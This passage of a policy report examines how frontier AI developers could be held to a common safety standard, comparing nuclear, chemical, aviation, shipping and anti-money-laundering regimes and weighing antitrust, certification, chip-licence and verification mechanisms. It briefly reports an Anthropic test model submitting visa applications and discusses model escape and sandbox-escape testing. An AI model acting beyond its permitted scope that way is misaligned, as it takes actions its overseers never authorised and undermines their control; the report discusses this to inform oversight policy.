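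The companies' record on earlier voluntary commitments is discouraging. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that seven AI companies made such commitments in July 2023 and eight more did so that September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these kinds of commitments. The average score was 53% overall and only 17% for securing model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but customers and rivals had no way to know.

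### Who receives the reports?

Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The text names no public authority that must see the findings or could punish a company for ignoring them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The task force has since filled part of this gap. In October it told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The directive was prompted by an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for companies to warn the government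 early of breaches and other problems.

But having a place to send reports does not yet provide a means of enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. It commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and began a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for settling the government's approach.

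### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry has one of the strongest records of self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they expected another serious accident at any plant to threaten every company.

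INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes staff from other operators, watches people at work, examines records and compares the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The chief executives see one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing. A poor rating also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

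The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can shut a plant down. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why that power mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure contributed to the change, but it had failed while the plant was still allowed to run.

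Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

### A pledge without inspection in chemicals

American chemical companies tried a weaker arrangement. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the industry's US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. For more than a decade, the programme did not require outside inspections or set penalties for breaking the codes.

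Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies did. This could have been because companies with worse problems had more reason to join. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared similar plants in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Members may have gained a better reputation without having to cut their pollution.

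The White House accord is stronger than early Responsible Care because it requires an outside auditor. But it has neither INPO's common ratings nor a regulator ready to act on them.

### Do AI companies meet the conditions?

INPO's members had a strong interest in one another's safety, partly because Congress made them share the costs of a serious accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damages exceed the responsible plant's own insurance, every operator must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. AI companies have no such arrangement. A disaster at one company might bring harsh rules for all of them, but rivals could gain customers from a smaller failure.

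Nuclear operators could also show each other their methods with little risk of losing customers, since most had a local monopoly when they founded INPO. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers, so a Google inspector who read OpenAI's training logs would learn what a competitor most wants to know. AI companies would therefore need inspectors from independent organisations, which are short of staff.

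Losing insurance could serve as a penalty, but only if the companies need insurance. American law requires nuclear operators to carry it, so losing it would close a plant. A frontier developer without such a duty can choose to bear the risk itself. Every American nuclear operator also belonged to INPO, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not signed the accord. If those four advanced quickly, the six signatories would come under pressure to weaken their promises.

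It helps that there are only six companies, because their chief executives can meet in one room and none could easily break a standard unnoticed. Their outside auditors could also soon begin producing comparable results if they agreed on common tests. But the companies most lack a serious consequence that a member can't escape by leaving.

### The Frontier Model Forum and a possible watchdog

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists the Forum's aims as advancing safety research, developing best practices and helping companies share information with governments, researchers and civil society. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, weaknesses in their systems and worrying new capabilities.

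This work can improve a standard. Companies that have seen different attacks can describe them in the same terms, and the Forum can turn a method that works at one company into guidance for the others. But the Forum does not inspect its members or order them to stop a training run. Membership is voluntary, so a company could leave if the Forum tried to punish it.

In July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a more powerful body, an independent watchdog to vet models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that licenses and inspects American stockbroking firms. Almost every firm that deals with the public has to belong, and FINRA can fine a firm or expel it from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves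 FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

The plan has made uneven progress. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation but did not complete it. In October, Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, might let industry leaders establish such an organisation.

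Much would depend on its design, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator that the White House controls. But Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations can have only a narrow role and can't replace public oversight. FINRA's example supports Steele's point, because its power to expel members depends on a law that makes membership compulsory.

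Without such a law, companies could try to create a penalty by contract. Each might deposit money with a neutral body and lose it if auditors found a breach. Suppose a company could gain $2 billion by skipping a safeguard, and auditors catch half of all breaches. The deposit would have to exceed $4 billion to deter the company. A rich company could afford that, but the contract would be useful only if courts would enforce it, and they won't enforce an agreement that violates competition law.

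### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining whether they had good effects. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

| What rival developers might agree | Likely antitrust risk |
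|---|---|
| To use the same test for whether a model can escape its sandbox | Low, because each company still decides what to build and sell |
| To warn each other about incidents | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| To stop training at the same perplexity | High, because the agreement limits how good their products can become |
| To delay their next models by six weeks | High, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |
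| To deny chips or computing to a developer that fails an audit | High, because it resembles a group boycott |

The last of these could be a powerful penalty, since Nvidia is a signatory. Nvidia would have much more legal freedom to stop supplying a reckless developer on its own than to do so by agreement with that developer's competitors.

An agreement that restrains competition is not legal just because its motive is good. In 1978 a professional society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers competing on price might design unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument, holding that antitrust law does not let an industry defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would have to make a similar argument, that racing each other is dangerous.

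Companies can also use cooperation on safety as a cover for delaying safeguards. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to introduce them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement to slow AI would differ if it delayed dangerous capabilities instead of safeguards, but a judge would have to decide which it delayed.

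### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Plaintiffs in an antitrust case would have to prove that the companies actually agreed. Several companies may favour the same policy because they face the same risk, and under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, similar conduct alone is not enough to support a claim. Private messages arranging a pause would be much stronger evidence. Companies can legally join together to ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict them all. But plaintiffs who win can receive three times their losses, so even an uncertain claim could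 discourage companies from talking to each other.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about shared tests and incident warnings, which companies can legally begin now with lawyers present. A waiver would matter much more for the coordinated voluntary pause that Altman told his staff OpenAI might seek.

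For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the problem. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC set a useful precedent in 2014, when they stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement on AI could list what companies may share and what they should leave out. A company could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it.

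Guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the White House's support for the accord does not give its signatories immunity. An exemption from Congress could protect them in American courts, but they would still have to satisfy competition authorities in Europe and elsewhere. If governments want everyone to slow down, requiring it by law would be safer than asking competitors to arrange it among themselves.

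### Would the companies write rules to suit themselves?

Companies can misuse a standards body even when its rules concern safety. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting against allowing rival plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code. The proposal to allow it failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the Association's role in setting standards did not protect the steel companies from antitrust liability.

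Large AI developers could similarly favour rules that newcomers can't afford. A $1 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but would take a fifth of the annual revenue of a startup that earns $5 million. The usual reply is that expensive requirements should apply only to frontier models, and a company that can pay to train one can also pay for the audit. This is persuasive as long as the threshold for these requirements is high enough to exempt small companies and doesn't depend on using the leading companies' own methods.

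The opposite danger, that companies will write rules too weak to affect them, looks more serious for loss of control. Suppose six companies are negotiating how soon staff must respond to an alarm, and the shortest limits they would accept are 10, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, 6 hours and 24 hours. If all six must agree, the limit will be 24 hours. A vote of four to two could set it at 60 minutes, but the two outvoted companies could leave if membership is voluntary. The accord avoids this dispute by letting each company set its own minimum standards. So far, there is more evidence that the accord is lenient than that it is an attempt to shut out newcomers.

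Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* is about making AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Outsiders need the companies' expertise to write good rules, because few people elsewhere have run tens of thousands of agents or investigated an escape. The companies can supply that expertise without holding a controlling vote. Independent members could hold the majority on the committee that writes the rules, and the committee could publish each company's proposals and objections. A public agency could then approve the rules or send them back, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with FINRA's.

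## How could national regulators apply one standard to every developer?

A public agency can approve or reject an industry's rules only in its own country, and frontier developers work in several. Governments could enforce one standard without a world regulator. Each would write the agreed text into its own law, as American states do with the National Electrical Code, and a national regulator would license or test the developers in its territory. The regulators would then accept each other's certificates, which is called mutual recognition. A model that passed its tests in Britain could be sold in Japan without repeating them.

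Mutual recognition saves money but requires regulators to trust each other. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The agreement did not come into operation until 2017, largely because each side first had to confirm that the other's inspectors were competent. AI regulators would have an extra reason for doubt, since a developer could get certified in the most lenient country in the group and then sell in all the others.

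Checking each other in pairs would also take countries a lot of work. Twenty countries form 190 pairs, while a central body could assess them all with 20 audits. Common tests would make either method easier. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes work by the Appia Foundation to make companies' safety practices interoperable across jurisdictions. IFP, an American think tank, wants countries with national AI institutes to collaborate on guidelines for the risks of automated AI research.

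### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a central body of this kind, an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify a country's regulation in place of certifying each company there, an approach called jurisdictional certification. The plan covers civilian AI only and has five steps:

1. The IAIO writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
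2. Each country puts the standards into law. In the paper's example, a country issues separate licences for large models, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre that rented computing power to an unlicensed developer could lose its own licence.
3. The IAIO audits the country. It checks whether the law matches the standards and whether the regulator is able to enforce it.
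4. A country that passes receives a certificate. One without enough experts can ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, but it still has to impose any penalties itself.
5. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

This approach suits loss of control because the certificate would cover everything the national regulator licenses, including models that a company never sells.

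Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to adopt the trade bans to get its own certificate. Punishing another country normally means losing some trade, so each government would rather leave it to others. Under this rule, a government that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, and enforcement would become the default. However, the founding members would need more political will to start such a scheme, and if one large market left, others could follow.

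National regulators would do the inspecting, so foreign officials would not need to see a company's training code. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants. The IAIO would still have to understand frontier training well enough to write standards for it, and its staff could leak what they learned.

The import ban looks like the weakest part of the plan. A customs officer can't tell whether a carmaker used a banned model to design its brakes, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A country could block a cloud service more easily. Some evidence supports attaching penalties to a treaty. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), a review of studies by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, found that treaties outside trade and finance had mostly not achieved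 their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to make them work better.

### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each country oversees its airlines, airports and pilots. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but its member countries can. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses other countries against ICAO's standards and can keep out the airlines of a country that falls short. When ICAO found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, it organised both pressure and help. According to Trager and colleagues, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people on site, and the country resolved the problem.

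Recognizing another country's certificate failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators around the world had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days later, after most other major regulators.

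Most frontier AI developers are American, so smaller countries would be tempted to accept whatever the American regulator decided, even if that regulator had grown too close to the companies. Europe's aviation regulator carried out its own review of the 737 MAX before letting it fly again, and an AI agreement should give each country the same right to run its own tests.

### Shipping

A ship follows the safety laws of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose the flag. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage, although few shipowners are based there. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes the common rules and has audited all its members since 2016, but it can't punish them.

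Ports impose the penalties. Their inspectors board foreign ships and detain unsafe ones, including those registered in countries that never joined the relevant treaty. European and Canadian ports also publish white, grey and black lists of countries, based on how often they detain each country's ships. These ports detained more than 9% of the ships they inspected in 2000 and about 3% in 2019. Safer ships probably explain part of the fall, but inspectors also changed how they choose which ships to board.

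A ship can have valid certificates and still be unsafe. The Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* had its papers in order when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. Denying entry also affects only those who want to enter. More recently, tankers carrying Russian oil have avoided Western inspectors by using other ports.

### Money laundering

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Within a year, FATF published its first 40 recommendations without a treaty. Teams from other countries assess whether a government has adopted the right laws and whether it achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public grey list and the worst on a black list. Banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

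*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was put on the grey list.

Governments have found it easier to change their money laundering laws than to enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of those it had assessed scored low or moderate on whether banks and other businesses prevented money laundering.

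Powerful countries also get gentler treatment. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for preventing criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies, but did not put it on the grey list. Congress later passed a law to fix the problem, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

### Which features carry over to AI

FATF's speed is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI standard soon. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on workshops about standards in other industries, recommends that the United States open talks in the G7 on an equivalent body for AI. FATF's experience also suggests that auditors should judge what regulators achieve as well as what their laws require. For loss of control, they might ask how many serious findings a regulator has made and how quickly developers fixed them.

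The ports' method is harder to copy. Regulators could test models that other countries had certified and publish the share that failed, which would expose a lenient regulator. But European and Canadian ports inspect about 17,000 ships a year, while a country might certify only five frontier models, and one failure among five could easily be chance. Auditors would therefore have to read the regulator's files and observe its work instead of relying on a failure rate.

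The other difficulty is that these regimes put pressure mainly on countries that need access to someone else's market. In frontier AI, the country with the most developers is also the richest market, so the pressure on it would be weaker. International certification would achieve little if that country had no law to certify.

### What American law might require

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that legislation has largely stalled but that Democrats, whose leaders support a bill, will take control of both houses in January. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

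In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had converged on "remarkably similar prescriptions". However, OpenAI and Anthropic had disagreed on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

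Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, bases its proposal on the FAA. A qualified outsider would test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those four grounds, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The framework also proposes investing in society's ability to withstand biological and other threats, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

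*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists six minimum conditions for a federal law. One is that developers must not set the safety standards alone.

| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Amodei, June 2026 | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | CAISI before release; certified private assessors at intervals | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects | The government at first; approved private assessors later |
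| Can the government stop a release? | No | Yes, for four kinds of risk | Yes, by a procedure fixed in advance |
| Who checks the company's internal work | Private assessors, who report to CAISI | Not a main element in June; embedded evaluators added in September | Independent assessors, who audit general safety practices |

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the plan's effectiveness would depend heavily on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year and five companies each released four models in that time, half the models would go on sale without an evaluation. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the risks CAISI would evaluate. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks government assessment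 could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

Under Amodei's plan, unlike the other, test results have consequences, but those consequences depend on how the regulator defines "unacceptable" risk. A regulator could use the same power to approve almost everything or almost nothing. Both plans also focus on release, which may be too late to prevent loss of control. Amodei's later proposals, the five principles of November, address this better by adding embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement and slower frontier development to his earlier demands for risk assessment and testing.

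The US government has already held back models without such a law. In June it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to withdraw them briefly. It also asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6. ARI calls these actions a de facto licensing scheme. They show that the government can act quickly, but the companies had no published standard to meet, and foreign regulators had no certificate to recognise.

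Bills in Congress range more widely than the companies' plans. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until they joined a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, outlawing superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pausing advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

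### From national law to international standards

OpenAI would start with state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) expects matching state laws to lead to a national standard, which would then prepare the way for a global framework led by the United States. By September he wanted countries to adopt compatible ways of measuring capabilities, managing risk and deciding when development should slow or stop. He also wanted frontier developers to begin a voluntary standard without waiting for governments.

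Compatible rules are easier to agree on than identical ones, but they leave more to interpretation. Two countries might both require a developer to stop when its safeguards fall behind, but one might make the developer prove that its safeguards are adequate while the other makes the regulator prove that they are inadequate. The two countries' certificates would then mean different things, so the shared text must at least specify who bears the burden of proof.

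The first step of Amodei's three-step plan of September is to embed evaluators inside the companies. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on this order. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project, also proposes domestic regulation, although AI Futures Project had earlier proposed an international effort.

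All of these plans depend on Congress or the president. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Should federal law override state law?

California and New York already have frontier AI laws, and Illinois has approved one. Congress could pre-empt these laws, replacing them with a single federal one. In July 2025 the Senate considered a similar measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The ban included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

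OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common parts of the state laws, add a role for CAISI, and override state laws on the same risks. One argument for this is that developers would face a single set of rules. Another, made in OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI*, is that the United States needs a strong national foundation before it can lead on global standards. A foreign regulator would also find one federal certificate easier to recognise than several state ones.

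Khan objects mainly to the timing. Congress can override a state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace it. In the meantime, developers might face no working rules at all. As an example of such delay, she cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents that companies must report.

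OpenAI says federal law should override state laws once a comprehensive federal framework is "in place". That could mean when Congress passes the law or when CAISI can carry it out, which could be several years apart. A bill could remove the ambiguity by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had working tests and enough staff. Meanwhile, OpenAI has supported more state legislation. In September, Lehane endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified independent assessors and another to regulate AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them.

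ARI would let federal rules override state law only after Congress had enacted a strong law, and only for specific federal tasks such as testing models for catastrophic risk. Companies that complied with federal rules could still be sued under state law. This is a sensible precaution because those lawsuits could hold companies accountable if the federal regulator is weak or politically compromised.

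One possible compromise is to model AI law on US workplace safety law. Narayanan and colleagues describe how 22 states run their own programmes, and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can take over from a state that falls below federal requirements. States may also set stricter rules. A similar AI law would amount to jurisdictional certification inside one country, with the federal government auditing the states. It would give foreign regulators a national minimum to recognise while leaving California's law in place.

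### Small developers

Separate national rules would multiply the fixed costs that small developers face. Brundage and colleagues estimate the price of a limited audit at a range whose midpoint is $450,000. At that price, a company selling in 20 countries that each required their own audit would pay $9 million. With mutual recognition it would pay for only one audit, and the saving could determine whether a startup sells abroad.

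OpenAI wants the requirements to apply only to a few well-resourced laboratories. Khan replies that audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for a startup about to become one of them. A levy on the largest developers could pay for a newcomer's first evaluation.

Regulators can also help small companies comply. Narayanan and colleagues describe an OSHA service that pauses enforcement while it helps organisations meet the rules, and they recommend a pilot office for AI in the US Department of Commerce. A similar service could reasonably excuse a startup's late paperwork, but it shouldn't excuse poor isolation of its models, because a model can escape from a small company as easily as from a large one.

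### Open-weight and copied models

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could not meet some requirements that a shared standard would probably contain. They can't stop every copy during a drill, monitor what other people's agents do, or restore safeguards that users have removed. A government order to reverse a release would also do little, because people would keep the files they had downloaded. Applying the same requirements to every developer would therefore ban open-weight models above the threshold.

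Lehane argues that frontier safety rules should not become a disguised policy on open weights. Most open models compete on cost, control and speed, and some help defenders protect their systems. This is a good reason to set the threshold high enough to exempt them. But he expects open models to approach today's frontier, so the exemption would only postpone the question of how to regulate them.

A standard could hold every developer to the same low level of risk but accept different evidence that they meet it. A company that kept its weights private could rely partly on its ability to monitor the model and shut it down. An open-weight developer would have to show before release that the model could not cause a serious loss of control even without safeguards. This may be easy to show for a weak model but impossible for a very capable one.

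Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can transfer abilities without the original safeguards, and the copy may stay below a compute threshold. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

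Capability tests would apply equally to distilled models, which is a strong reason to use them alongside a compute threshold. Regulators could also require developers to declare whose outputs they had trained on. Companies that sell access to frontier models could watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. These measures would not reach a developer in a country that had not adopted the standard, unless the developer wanted customers or chips from countries that had.

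### Companies that move

A developer could move to a country with weaker rules, much as a shipowner can choose where to register a ship. Whether the developer would still have to meet the standard depends on what makes a developer subject to the law.

| What the law attaches to | Whom it reaches | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's home country | Local developers, including their internal models | Move its headquarters |
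| The data centre | Anyone who trains a model there | Rent computers in another country |
| The sale | Foreign developers that want local customers | Use the model only internally, or give up the market |
| The supply of chips | Developers anywhere that need new chips | Use chips it already has, or buy from another supplier |

A company can move its legal headquarters to a new country much faster than it can build a large data centre there with its own power supply. Licensing data centres would therefore make relocation slower and more expensive. But developers can train in data centres they don't own, so certified countries would also have to prevent their companies from renting abroad to avoid the rules.

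Jurisdictional certification could make it harder for developers to avoid the standard by moving to another country. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose access to certified markets and new chips, while one that moved to a certified country would face the same minimum standard as before. Some companies would still move to whichever certified country enforced the standard least strictly, so the IAIO would need to audit a country again soon after a frontier developer arrived.

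### Market access as a sanction

Losing a large market can cost a developer much more than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, losing that market would cost the company about $9 billion a year at its mid-2026 revenue rate, more than six times the maximum fine under the AI Act.

Companies do change their practices to keep access to such a market. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the EU's privacy rules for this reason, according to Trager and colleagues. But a company can also choose to stay out, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld Llama models that could process images from the EU, citing the unpredictability of EU regulation. A developer that expected to reach superintelligence first might accept losing a few years of European sales.

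Exclusion also hurts the country that imposes it. Hospitals and software companies that depend on a model can't replace it quickly, so a regulator might hesitate to withdraw it even after a serious breach. A ban on new customers, followed by a wider ban after a fixed period, would be a more believable threat.

In July, Sam Altman called for a US-led international forum that would set AI standards and reward the countries and companies that follow them with access to AI technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes enforcement as the open question. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution urged the G7 to accept the companies' help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Access would be a valuable reward for a country with no frontier developer, but a weaker incentive for one that could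 build its own models.

### Chip licences as a sanction

A country that makes essential hardware can restrict developers that don't need its customers. The United States has long required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips by renting them in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since November 19 a new US rule has also required suppliers to get licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

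The sanction could be powerful because it could delay a developer's releases, which would matter a great deal to any company racing its competitors. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely.

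As it stands, though, the rule does not enforce a safety standard. Whether a data centre needs a licence depends on which country its customers come from. A Chinese developer can't escape the restriction by isolating its agents better, so the rule gives it no reason to improve its safeguards. To enforce a common standard, regulators would have to base licences at least partly on certification and give developers a clear way to regain access after fixing a breach. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, because governments also restrict exports for geopolitical reasons. The more weight governments give to those reasons, the less a country gains by complying with the standard.

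Chip licences also act slowly. Withholding new chips doesn't stop a model that is already running, and each restriction encourages the target to develop its own supply. A regulator facing an immediate danger would need to order the data centre to stop running the model, and only the government of the country where the data centre is located can give that order.

Other countries have some leverage over American developers too. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands or Taiwan could in theory refuse supplies until the United States met the standard, but both depend on American military protection, and doing so would badly damage their own companies. A joint threat by many countries to restrict access to their markets would be more plausible, provided they had agreed in advance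 on what would trigger it.

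## How could rival countries verify compliance?

Governments can't credibly threaten sanctions over a breach they have no way of detecting. An American regulator can demand an American developer's records, but no court could make a Chinese developer show its records to Washington, or an American one show them to Beijing. Each government would want evidence that it could trust even if the other was trying to cheat. It would need to confirm three things:

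- Nobody in the other country is carrying out a training run that its government has not declared.
- The declared runs follow the agreed rules, such as a limit on training compute.
- The model that evaluators tested is the one the developer is actually using.

Neither country is likely to let foreign inspectors read its developers' code and weights, although that would be the most direct way to verify compliance. An inspector who copied the weights would have the finished model, and the code would reveal training methods that took years to develop. A company that redacts METR's reports to protect its research would be very unlikely to show its code to a rival government.

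Most proposals therefore rely on evidence about the chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories, fill large buildings and use a lot of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated how close 20 such methods were to practical use. The table gives the ratings for the main ones.

| Method | What it helps to check | Readiness in April 2026 |
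|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Undeclared runs | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Location checks by signal delay | Undeclared runs | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| On-site inspection | Declared sites and the chips in them | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Undeclared sites | Usable now for finding large sites |
| Chips that attest what they ran | Declared runs, and which model is in use | Needs research and development |
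| Replaying parts of a training run | Declared runs | Needs research and development |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Declared runs, and which model is in use | Needs research and development |

Ansari points out the mismatch: the methods that a treaty would need most are the least mature.

### Counting chips

Suppose a country secretly wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. Each of its chips delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. The run then takes

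10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

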